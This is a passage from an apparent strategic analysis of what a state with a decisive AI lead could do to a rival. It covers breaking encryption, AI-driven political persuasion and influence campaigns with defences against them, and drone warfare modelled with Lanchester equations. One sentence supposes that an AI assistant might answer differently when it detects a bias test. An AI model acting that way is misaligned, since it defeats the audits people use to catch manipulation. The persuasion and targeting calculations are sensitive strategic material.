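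Governments' own equipment is harder to change. Some devices check their built-in software using a method fixed in hardware, so the owner may have to replace the whole device. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that important American federal systems must switch to post-quantum methods for setting up keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031, with the rest to follow by 2035. Britain also aims to finish by 2035. These dates reflect expectations about quantum computers, and a mathematical discovery that let ordinary computers break RSA would not give governments the same warning.

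### Messages the leader has already recorded

New ciphers cannot protect old messages. The leader can store encrypted traffic today and read it when a method becomes available, and the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting it for this purpose. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to replace the cipher, and *z* the number of years until someone can break it. When the left side is larger, some secrets will come out too early. A ministry that finishes its migration in 2035 and needs 20 years of secrecy is safe only if nobody breaks the old scheme before 2055. Cloudflare now expects quantum computers to do so much sooner than that, and a leader in AI might not need one.

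The rival no longer controls those recordings, so no defence can deny this gain. The rival can only find out which secrets it has exposed and change the ones it still can, such as passwords, agents' identities or war plans. The volume of recorded traffic used to give some protection because an intelligence agency could not read it all, but AI systems can now search and summarise it cheaply.

How much the rival loses also depends on how it set up its keys. Prince explains in *CloudFlare, PRISM, and Securing SSL Ciphers* that with older web encryption, a website used the same private key for every session, so an attacker who worked out that key could read everything recorded earlier. Newer systems create a fresh key for each session and then delete it. If each key cost $10,000 of computing to break, the leader could read a few chosen conversations but not a million. That protection disappears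 if the leader's AI finds a way to break keys for almost nothing.

### How states lose secrets around the cipher

States have lost many of their secrets without anyone breaking a sound cipher. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. A rival's messages could be exposed in the same way today if it bought encryption equipment, or an AI-written encryption program, that it could not inspect.

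Germany's wartime Enigma machine had over 150 quintillion settings, according to ZME Science's *AI Would Obliterate the Enigma Code in Minutes*. At 10¹⁸ guesses a second, a computer could now try them all in about three minutes. Codebreakers in the 1940s lacked that speed, so they exploited operators' habits, such as opening weather reports with the same words every day. They guessed a phrase and tried it at each position in the intercepted message. Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, so they could reject any position where a letter in the phrase matched the encrypted letter. For a 20-letter phrase, this eliminated more than half the positions. Modern ciphers are designed to stay secure even when the attacker knows part of a message, but people still choose predictable passwords and send keys by email.

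Insiders and compromised devices can expose messages even when the cipher is perfect. John Walker, an American naval officer, sold cipher keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years until his arrest in 1985. A phone has to display a message in plain text, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in its software can read it. Access that a government builds in for its own police can also help a foreign state. *The FBI Wants You to Know it Has Not Changed its Position* (Knodel, 2024) describes how Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon used the wiretapping systems that American law requires in telephone networks.

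*Traffic analysis* uses the pattern of messages instead of their contents. If a headquarters that normally sends 20 messages a day suddenly sends 500 to its missile units, an observer can guess that something is about to happen. AI could compare such patterns across thousands of transmitters. The rival can hide them by sending a message of the same size every minute, day and night, and filling it with random data when there is nothing to say. That is easy on a ministry's link to an embassy, but a radio that transmits constantly also reveals its position.

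### A terabyte carried by hand

If the rival stops trusting every cipher with a short key, it can go back to the one-time pad. A one-terabyte drive of random key can encrypt 100 million messages of 10 kilobytes each, enough for one message every minute for about 190 years. A courier takes one copy of the drive to an embassy, the ministry keeps the other, and both sides erase each part of the key as they use it.

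The pad alone does not stop the leader from altering messages. If the leader correctly guesses that XQBMWL means ATTACK, it can add the difference between ATTACK and RETIRE to the encrypted word, and the recipient will read RETIRE. The leader does not need to have the key to do this. To prevent it, the sender can attach a check code that nobody can reliably forge. This uses a few dozen more bytes of random key per message and takes up less than 1 per cent of the drive in total. The pad must also be truly random. If a faulty or rigged generator produces the terabyte of key from a short starting number, the leader's AI may be able to reconstruct the whole pad.

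The rival also has to guard the drive. If a courier copies it for the leader, the leader can read every later message without the sender or the recipient noticing. Staff would have to write and decrypt messages on machines that have never been online, and move only the encrypted text to a connected machine. A submarine can collect its drive in port, but getting messages to it at sea is a separate problem.

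The Pentagon has ordered its components to phase out keys delivered in advance as protection against quantum computers by the end of 2030, with exemptions for some older systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Orders Rapid Shift to Post-Quantum Crypto*. Public-key schemes are much easier to manage, and a state that expects to lead in mathematics may reasonably accept the risk that a rival will break them. A state that is far behind in AI has more reason to keep delivering keys by courier for its most important links.

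Couriers could serve a ministry with 150 embassies. It would need 150 pairs of drives if all messages passed through the capital, or 11,175 pairs if every embassy had to reach every other directly. A bank cannot send a courier to each of ten million customers, or to people who have not yet opened an account. If the rival protects the people and machines at both ends, it can probably keep its most sensitive messages secret no matter how good the leader's mathematics is. But its wider economy will still depend on public-key schemes that nobody has proved secure.

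## Swaying a rival's public and officials

A leader good at persuasion can change what a rival does without breaking into anything. It could help a friendlier candidate win an election, weaken support for an alliance, or talk a minister into a bad treaty. Russia's campaigns in the United States, for example, aim mainly to undermine support for Ukraine, according to Darren Linvill, a propaganda researcher quoted in KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). The rival can respond by controlling the channels that carry such messages or by making people harder to persuade.

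### Reach, shift and persistence

The effect of a campaign on an election depends on three factors:

change in support = reach × shift × persistence

*Reach* is the share of voters who take in the message, *shift* is the average change in support among those voters, and *persistence* is the share of that change that remains on polling day. As an invented example, suppose the leader's AI talks to 5 per cent of voters and raises a candidate's support among them by 10 percentage points, and 40 per cent of that shift lasts. The candidate's support across the whole electorate rises by 0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 percentage points. In a country with 10 million voters, 500,000 people talk to the AI, 50,000 change their minds and 20,000 vote differently.

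If 0.2 per cent of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 0.4 points. That is enough to decide only a very close election, such as the 2016 presidential vote in Michigan, which Donald Trump won by 0.23 points.

Even a perfectly persuasive AI would need to reach many voters. If it converted every person it talked to, and all of them had initially opposed the candidate, support would still rise by only 2 points. The leader would get the same 2 points by reaching half the electorate with the original, much weaker persuader. Without either change, it could still raise its gain from 0.2 points to 0.5 by saving its campaign for the last day, when almost none of the shift has time to fade.

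Because the factors multiply, several modest defences can together remove most of the effect. Three defences that each cut a different factor by 30 per cent would reduce it from 0.2 points to about 0.07.

| Defence | Factor it mainly reduces |
|---|---|
| Checking who runs an account | Reach |
| Exposing and removing fake networks | Reach |
| Warnings, inoculation and media education | Shift |
| Records of where an image or recording came from | Shift, if the material is forged |
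| Trusted local sources | Shift and persistence |
| AI assistants that answer back | Persistence |

### What the experiments measured

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to the AI for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The AI was most persuasive when it was instructed to supply facts and evidence, which shifted agreement by 10.6 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift it by 15.9 points, but that about 30 per cent of the AI's factual claims would then be inaccurate.

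A lead in general AI capability brought only a small advantage. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model shifted agreement by about 1.6 points more. If that trend continued, a leader with a thousand times as much computing power would gain less than 5 points, which would raise the 0.2 in the earlier example to 0.3. Training for persuasion could matter more. The researchers had a small open-weight model write 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the most convincing. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A rival could therefore build a strong persuader, at least by 2025 standards.

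Hause Lin and colleagues tested persuasion during real elections. Before the 2024 US vote, they paired 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and the participants knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports a shift of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles produced shifts of about ten points, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site. Americans may have been harder to persuade because most already had firm opinions about Trump.

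*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of the preprint that compared AI with debate champions, with more experiments and a longer follow-up. It analyses 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

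The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much information it supplies. It replied with 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. People were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no connection with how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

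After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a separate follow-up found no remaining effect on donations. If an AI had a 1.9-point effect on 5 per cent of voters, it would raise overall support by about 0.1 points. Studies that followed up sooner found that more of the effect lasted. About a third of the shift in Lin's American study remained after a month, as did 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o in the large British study. A leader would therefore do best to persuade people shortly before a vote, or to keep talking to them.

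All these researchers paid people to take part, and none had a rival persuader argue the other side to the same person. Outside an experiment, voters can end the chat and hear competing messages all day. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for how hard it is to get voters' attention. In two experiments with 10,417 people in total, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by human campaigners. The team estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of finding an audience, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning.

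At those prices, persuading 100,000 voters would cost at most $7.4 million, which any large state could afford. But Chen and colleagues found that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand, because few voters will start a political conversation with a chatbot. A defender should therefore worry most about anything that would give the leader a large, willing audience.

### What foreign campaigns have achieved

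So far, foreign campaigns have been much better at producing material than at reaching an audience. Around Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state posted a recording, probably made with AI, in which the businessman Terry Gou seemed to endorse a candidate. Microsoft reported that YouTube removed it before many people had heard it. Later that year, bots that Microsoft also linked to China attacked American politicians, including Marco Rubio, then a senator. According to Portfolio's *Microsoft* (2024), the bots attracted little engagement, although Microsoft did not estimate how many Americans had seen the posts. China denied interfering.

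The American midterm elections of November 2026 followed a similar pattern. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that Doppelgänger, a Russian operation, made more than 150,000 posts on X, targeting Israel and the coming French elections as well as the midterms. Three groups of accounts linked to China mostly drew attention from one another. UA.NEWS's *2026 U.S. Elections* describes a study of six races in which the monitoring company Cyabra judged about one in nine posts to be inauthentic, but real users accounted for 99.8 per cent of views on X. Cyabra could not tell who ran the fake accounts and found no evidence that they had changed any votes.

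One Russian group, Storm-1516, did find an audience. In October 2026 it released two fake videos, probably made with AI, about a Democratic Senate candidate. Fifteen bots shared them at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and it reached roughly 857,000 views within a day. Even if every view had come from a different American voter, that would be only about half a per cent of the country's registered voters. The effect on one state could be larger, but nobody has published how many viewers believed the video.

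Election results are a poor substitute for such a measurement. Campaigners, mostly Republicans, spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in 2026. Two Democrats shown in notorious ones won anyway, but they might have won by more without the advertisements. The most careful measurement of a foreign campaign predates current AI. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful relationship between nearly 1,500 Americans' exposure to Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 and changes in their attitudes or voting. One per cent of the users received 70 per cent of the exposure.

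These results are only weak evidence of what a decisive AI lead would make possible. Investigators can count only the campaigns they detect, which may be the clumsier ones. Most of those campaigns used AI to produce posts and videos, but the British experiments found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message. An AI that could keep up friendships with a million people for months would be a different kind of threat from a bot that posts slogans. Covert operations have reportedly begun to hold two-way conversations.

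### Making people harder to persuade

A warning reduces the shift if it gives people a reason to distrust the source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken economic belief with ChatGPT. Those who first read that the model was biased against their party argued more and changed their minds 28 per cent less than those who got no warning. In the earlier example, a warning with the same effect would lower the gain from 0.2 points to 0.14.

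Simply labelling a speaker as AI seems to do much less. Chen and colleagues found no difference between a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI and one that claimed to be human. The stronger warning also left people with more of their mistaken beliefs, because the chatbot they distrusted in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was correcting errors. A government that teaches its public to distrust AI will find it harder to use AI against the leader's falsehoods.

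*Inoculation* shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique before someone uses it on them. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short inoculation videos as YouTube advertisements. Viewers became about 5 per cent better at recognising techniques such as emotional language and false choices. The test did not measure whether they resisted a real campaign. The videos may also be poorly suited to countering AI persuasion, since today's models persuade mainly by making many factual claims.

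Media education has mixed results. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) gave people short tips for spotting false news. The tips improved their ability to tell false headlines from mainstream ones by 26.5 per cent in the United States and 17.5 per cent among well-educated Indians, but had no measurable effect in a largely rural part of northern India. Finland, which teaches these skills from early childhood, has repeatedly come first in the Media Literacy Index, published by the Open Society Institute in Sofia. But the index uses measures such as press freedom, school results and trust in other people to estimate how resilient a country should be, and does not record how many foreign campaigns fail there.

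Finland's more useful advantage may be that people trust its news organisations. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 67 per cent of Finns said they trusted most news most of the time, compared with 30 per cent of Americans. A correction is more likely to work if it comes from a source people already believe, and that source can repeat it whenever the false claim returns. The AI experiments did not test this defence, because participants were talking to strangers.

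Taiwan relies on both trusted sources and quick replies. Its ministries aim to answer a rumour within two hours, in a short text with pictures that people can pass on. Poll workers also count paper ballots in public, so when videos alleging fraud spread after the 2024 election, fact-checkers could point to a process that voters had watched. Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing opposed, won with 40 per cent of the vote, but his party lost its majority in parliament. We can't infer from either result how much the defences achieved, since nobody knows how Taiwan would have voted without the campaigns or without the replies.

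A rival can also use AI to argue back. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) found that a conversation with AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent, and that the effect lasted at least two months. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that replies written for a particular conversation may work better than standard ones. The rival's AI need not be as good as the leader's, because a small model can be persuasive after suitable training. But its replies must reach the people who heard the leader's case. If only a tenth of them hear a reply, even a perfect one removes only a tenth of the effect.

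### Controlling who can reach them

Removing fake accounts works best when it happens early. X suspended the account that first posted the Storm-1516 videos by late the next day, but most of the views had probably already occurred. Influence campaigns on private messaging apps are even harder to counter, because researchers cannot see what spreads there. In 2025, the United States also scaled back its government teams for protecting elections, leaving more of the work to companies such as Meta and OpenAI.

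Identity checks could limit a leader that wants to run a million convincing accounts. A platform might require proof that each account belongs to a real person, without publishing the person's name. But the leader could then pay real people to post for it. Storm-1516 relies on influencers who already have an audience, and one of those who shared its video had advertised for paid partnerships. Warning users about a suspicious account is weaker than blocking it. The video spread even though X had publicly flagged the original account as possibly hiding its location.

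*Provenance* systems attach a signed record to a photo or video, showing how it was made and edited. These records can help a newspaper prove that its footage is real, but they do nothing against a misleading argument, and platforms often discard them. When the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube gave users any indication that the video was artificial.

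Platforms could also slow conversations down. The AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write short messages at human speed, so limiting the length and frequency of messages from strangers might remove much of that advantage. No platform appears to have tested this as a defence. The leader could respond by running more conversations at once, so the limit would also need identity checks.

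### Persuading a few officials

A leader may need to persuade only a handful of people if they control a decision, such as whether to sign a treaty or put forces on alert. Reaching them is then easy, and the average shift across a population is no longer a useful measure of persuasion. For example, the leader might get what it wants by persuading three of ten ministers, even if the other seven are immovable.

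Evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is mildly reassuring. In the large British study, giving the AI personal information increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. But these experiments used facts such as age, party and initial opinions. A leader that had stolen a minister's mail, or followed the minister's speeches and friendships for years, would know far more, and no experiment has tested persuasion with that kind of knowledge.

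Impersonation takes less skill than persuasion. In mid-2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers. An official can defeat this trick by calling back on a known number, however good the imitation is.

Sound decision procedures can help against real persuasion too. Suppose the leader has a 20 per cent chance of swaying any one official. If a decision needs three votes out of five and the officials judge independently, the leader's chance of success falls to about 6 per cent. The benefit disappears if all five read the same briefing, written with an AI assistant that the leader has influenced. Committee members therefore need separate sources of advice and enough time to use them, and they may not have that time in a crisis.

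### A public that relies on the leader's assistants

The leader's reach would be much greater if people in the rival country used the leader's AI assistants every day. They would ask political questions themselves, so the leader would not have to draw them into a conversation. In an American survey cited in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026), one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already seen election details in an AI search summary. Only 1 per cent called AI their most credible source, so people may absorb an assistant's slant without thinking of it as an authority.

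Suppose half of voters use the leader's assistant, its slant moves them by 2 points, and regular use stops the effect from fading. Support then changes by 1 point, five times as much as in the original example, although the assistant is far less persuasive in any one conversation. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations sustain the effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

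An assistant can also influence people without any instruction to persuade them. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 American voters discuss the presidential candidates with AI models, and the Democratic candidate's lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. Assistants from different countries already differ. CAISI, an American government body, reported in 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The American government has a stake in that result, but other researchers can repeat the tests.

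The rival can regularly test the leader's AI assistants for bias by asking them thousands of questions and comparing their answers with those of other models. This should catch crude propaganda, but bias in the choice of which true facts to mention first is much harder to prove. An assistant might also answer differently when it detects a test. To bias the answers, the leader's government would need its companies to cooperate, and they could lose foreign customers if anyone discovered the manipulation.

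A safer choice is to promote assistants that run on the rival's own computers. An open-weight model may still carry a slant from its training, but its developer cannot secretly change it before an election or see what people ask. If the locally run assistant is less capable, people may keep using the foreign service unless the government blocks it.

### What closing channels costs

Blocking foreign platforms and assistants is the surest way to reduce their reach, but a democracy that did this would give up some of what it is trying to defend. Its citizens would lose accurate information along with propaganda. In the large British study, 81 per cent of the AI's claims were accurate. Strict identity checks could expose dissidents and whistleblowers, and a government that can block foreign speech can use the same powers against its opponents at home.

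A defence of this kind has already done Romania serious harm. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, in which more than nine million people had voted, after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for that round's winner, Călin Georgescu. Nobody had established how many votes the campaign had changed. If the leader wants people to doubt their elections, causing one to be cancelled may achieve that almost as well as stealing it. Limits on fake accounts and automated messages, which apply regardless of content, damage debate less than content bans or a cancelled vote, and are easier to justify before anyone has measured a campaign's effect.

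## Winning a conventional war

If the leader cannot persuade or frighten a rival into giving way, it can try to defeat the rival's armed forces. In a conventional war, which both sides fight without nuclear weapons, the leader might occupy the rival's territory or replace its government. How much it gains depends heavily on how long victory takes and how many lives are lost. A state that expects to win in a week may go to war over an issue it would not consider worth three years of fighting.

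### What AI adds to armed forces

AI can search satellite images, radio intercepts and drone video for targets much faster than human analysts can. The United States has used it this way against Iran, according to Kiplinger's *Warfare Revolution*. AI can also speed up command, perhaps until combat moves too fast for people to follow. Scharre's *Hyperwar* calls this possibility a "singularity" in warfare. Weapons that steer themselves need no radio link for an enemy to jam. They can also be cheaper than crewed ones, since an aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat or life support.

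Generous and colleagues expect a government with powerful AI to have weapons two generations ahead and to make decisions in real time. Others doubt that armed forces can absorb the technology so easily. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary interviewed by Pruet and colleagues, says an unprepared military would be unable to take advantage of it, like a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. CNAS, an American think tank, warned in 2026 that general-purpose models fail in unfamiliar ways and are vulnerable to hacking.

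RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) examines four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. AI may change command less than expected. RAND's reasoning, as explained in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, is that front-line units will still know things that headquarters does not, however clever the AI at headquarters is. Whether a better army can conquer a weaker one depends more on numbers and hiding than on command.

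### Quality against quantity

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of this contest during the First World War. Let *A* be the number of the leader's units and *a* the number of enemy units that each of them destroys per day. Let *B* and *b* be the same figures for the rival. If every unit can see and shoot at the enemy, the two forces shrink at the rates

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

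MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows that *aA*² − *bB*² then stays constant throughout the battle. The winner is therefore the side that starts with the greater fighting strength, where

fighting strength = effectiveness × number²

Numbers are squared in calculating a force's strength because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. If the leader has 100 units and the rival 200, the leader's units must be four times as effective to make the strengths equal (4 × 100² = 1 × 200²). Equal strengths lead to a tie in which both sides wear down to nothing, as *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out, so the leader needs slightly more than fourfold effectiveness to win. But if both sides have 100 units, fourfold effectiveness lets the leader destroy the rival's whole force and keep 87 of its own units.

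The RAND team applied this square law to air combat. In its example, 950 cheap drones beat 300 fighters that are each nine times as effective, because 950² is 902,500 and 9 × 300² is 810,000. RAND also estimates that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as one type of robotic aircraft. At that ratio, the 950 drones would cost as much as 202 fighters, so the drone side would win while spending about a third less.

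RAND based the ninefold advantage on the Me 262, Germany's first jet fighter, which outclassed the propeller-driven American P-51. ScienceBlog reports that the team considers this about the most that quality can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. A decisive AI lead might achieve more, but at the same prices, drones would remain the cheaper way to win until each fighter was about 22 times as effective (4.7²).

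The drones' victory depends on all of them being able to fight at once. MacKay notes that when a small, far superior force meets a crowd of targets, the crowd may be unable to use its numerical advantage. Strength can then be proportional to numbers rather than their square. In that case, the 300 fighters would have a strength of 2,700 against the drones' 950, and would win with about 194 left.

Faster command could help the leader create that situation. In MacKay's example, 100 units that are three times as effective lose to 200 if they fight them all at once, but win with 58 left if they can fight them one half at a time. Range can matter just as much. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulated swarm battles and found that when the defenders' weapons fell short of a critical range, the effect was the same as making the attacking swarm 10 to 100 times larger.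 A rival whose drones cannot get close enough to shoot gains little by building more of them.

### Finding a hidden defender

Lanchester's square law assumes that both sides can see what they are shooting at. Seymour Deitchman changed this assumption in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962). Kisi and Hirose (1966), in *Winning Probability in an Ambush Engagement*, describe the situation as an ambush: the hidden side fires at troops in full view, who shoot back blindly into the area where they think it is. The attacker's losses follow the same equation as before, but the defender's become

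d*B*/d*t* = −*cAB*

where *c* is the rate at which one attacker's blind fire destroys any particular defender. Blind fire hits less often as the defenders become fewer, so *B* now appears on the right as well. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) gives the quantity that stays constant, which in this notation is *cA*² − 2*bB*. The attacker wins only if

*cA*² > 2*bB*

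Suppose 200 of the leader's units attack 100 of the rival's. With a clear target, each of the leader's units destroys 0.4 enemy units a day, and each of the rival's destroys 0.1. The rival hides its units among 2,000 places that look equally likely to contain one, and the leader fires at these places at random, so *c* is 0.4 ÷ 2,000, or 0.0002.

| Places where the rival's units might be | Leader's units left, of 200 | Rival's units left, of 100 |
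|---|---|---|
| All units in plain view (square law) | 194 | 0 |
| 500 | 122 | 0 |
| 800 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 60 |

In every row, the leader has twice as many units as the rival, and each is four times as effective. The leader still loses once there are more than eight places where a rival unit could plausibly be for each unit the rival really has. In this model, doubling the number of places helps the rival win as much as doubling its army would. Empty trenches and inflatable tanks count as places if the leader cannot tell them from occupied trenches and real tanks.

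AI can help both the side searching for forces and the side hiding them. The leader's AI can combine images, radar and radio signals to rule out hiding places. The rival can use what RAND calls "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate decoys, generate fake radio traffic and time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. War on the Rocks describes how such systems could also plant fake signals among genuine ones, so that the enemy's models are trained on bad data.

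RAND argues that even a superintelligence would struggle against this, partly because combining data from many sensors is an *NP-hard* problem, one that no known method always solves quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because finding the shortest route through many cities is also NP-hard, yet computers routinely find very good routes. RAND's simpler point, that no AI can analyse information its sensors never collected, is more convincing.

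Deitchman's model also overstates the defender's strength because it assumes the defender can shoot without revealing its position. Real guns produce flashes, heat and sound, which a fast AI could use to direct return fire before the crew had moved. Spreading out becomes dangerous if the leader can find the scattered units and attack each group in turn. MacKay calculates that a force fighting in ten separate groups has only a tenth of the strength it would have together.

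Neither model predicts real battles reliably. MacKay reports that when researchers fitted equations of this kind to battles such as Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, their best-fitting versions differed widely. The equations leave out terrain, supplies, training, morale and retreat. They help explain why hiding matters, but only actual wars can show whether armies manage to hide.

### Biddle's argument and the Gulf War

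Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces matters more than the quality of its weapons. Since 1918, capable armies have survived enormous firepower by using cover, spreading out, moving in small groups and keeping reserves far behind the front. An attacker who breaks through the first line meets another while the defender's reserves arrive. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, for example, the British controlled the air and had far more tanks, but a deep German defence stopped them after roughly ten kilometres.

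The 1991 Gulf War looks like strong evidence against Biddle. An American-led coalition drove Iraq's large army out of Kuwait after 38 days of bombing and about 100 hours of ground fighting. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Biddle calculated that fewer than one in 3,000 coalition soldiers was killed, less than a tenth of Israel's death rate in the Six-Day War of 1967.

Biddle attributes the outcome to Iraqi mistakes that modern weapons could exploit. Even Iraq's elite Republican Guard often piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were visible from thousands of metres away and could not stop a tank shell. At the battle of 73 Easting, Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. When researchers corrected such mistakes in a simulation of that battle, American losses rose sharply, even though neither side's weapons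 had changed.

The case suggests that a technological lead and a gap in skill each increase the other's effect, though a simulation is weaker evidence than a war, and Kuwait's open desert offered little cover. A rival facing a decisive AI lead would have little room for error, because the leader's sensors would detect more of its mistakes. Digging in properly takes training that many armies lack, though it does not require advanced AI.

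### Drones and the front line in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a more recent test. In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through thinly held Russian lines near Kharkiv and retook several thousand square kilometres in under two weeks. The following summer they attacked deep Russian minefields and trenches in the south, this time with Western tanks, and gained little. The depth of the defence explains the difference better than the quality of the weapons does, as Biddle would predict.

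Small drones then became the main cause of losses. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that these drones caused 60 to 70 per cent of the damage to Russian equipment. Drones can follow a single soldier into a trench, so ordinary cover protects troops less than it used to. But Watling and Reynolds also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

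Troops adapted by moving in groups of two or three and living in cellars, and the front moved slowly. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, estimated that Russia took about 4,800 square kilometres in 2025, or 0.8 per cent of Ukraine. At that pace, Russia would need about a century to take the rest. In *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* (January 2026), Seth Jones and Riley McCabe put Russian casualties since the invasion at about 1.2 million and found that Russia's main offensives had advanced 15 to 70 metres a day.

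Neither side in Ukraine has had a decisive AI lead, so the stalemate may be better evidence of what happens between two armies with similar drones than between a leader and a rival. Ukraine has also had foreign weapons and intelligence, which another rival might lack. Most drones in the war still had a human pilot and depended on a radio link in September 2024, according to Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*.

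That dependence has since weakened. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes Ukrainian drones that a pilot guides to a point outside the range of Russian jamming. Software then locks onto the target in the camera image and steers the drone the rest of the way. The technique dates from the 1970s and does not need a frontier model. A rival behind in general AI could use it too, especially since military models are often short of good battlefield data, which a state at war can collect.

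### What the rival can deny

A rival with a well-trained army, enough territory to fall back on and a large supply of decoys and cheap drones can probably deny the leader a quick conquest with few losses, though its cities may be ruined and it may suffer hundreds of thousands of casualties. If the army loses anyway, resistance among the population could still make occupation difficult. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (2011) models why even a large force struggles to suppress a small one scattered among civilians.

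Whatever defences the rival builds, the leader keeps its better forces and can still bomb from a distance, blockade ports or carry out a raid that ends before reserves arrive. Ships and aircraft are also much harder to hide than land forces, because they stand out against open water or sky. In *Future Warfare in the Western Pacific* (2016), Biddle and Ivan Oelrich argue that sensors work far better against these backgrounds than over land. This would help an island defend itself, because an invasion fleet would have to cross the water exposed to missiles hidden ashore, but the island's own supply ships would be just as exposed to attack.

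### If the leader can search every hiding place

Mass production of autonomous weapons could overcome the defence on land, because the leader would no longer have to guess where the rival's units were. Suppose the leader sends ten attack drones to each of the 2,000 places in the earlier example, and 70 per cent of drones fail. The chance that at least one gets through to any given place is 97 per cent. At $500 each, a typical price for a small attack drone in Ukraine, the 20,000 drones would cost $10 million.

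Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, so attacking 2,000 places with 20,000 drones would take less than 1% of a year's output. The number of pilots is the tighter limit. If each could fly ten drones a day, 200 pilots would need ten days to cover every place, and the defenders would have moved by then. Autonomous drones could attack all 2,000 places within an hour.

The rival could respond by adding more false positions. Each would cost the leader $5,000 in drones, so the rival would benefit if it could build one for less. That would change if the leader's AI could use reusable scouts to inspect hundreds of positions and send attack drones only to the real ones. A cheap decoy would then have to look convincing from a few metres away. The rival would need deeper shelters and its own autonomous interceptors, in numbers similar to the leader's drones.

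A country can lead in AI without having the factories it needs for a conventional war. If China were the rival, it might start with more of the necessary industry than the United States, since it makes most of the world's commercial drones. The rival would be much worse off if AI-driven growth also gave the leader the larger output, because the leader's forces would then be both better and more numerous.

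## Disarming a nuclear-armed rival

A leader that could win a conventional war would still hesitate to march on a rival's capital if the rival could destroy its cities in return. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a *second-strike capability*. To prevent retaliation, the leader would have to destroy, cut off or intercept almost every nuclear weapon the rival has, most of them within minutes.

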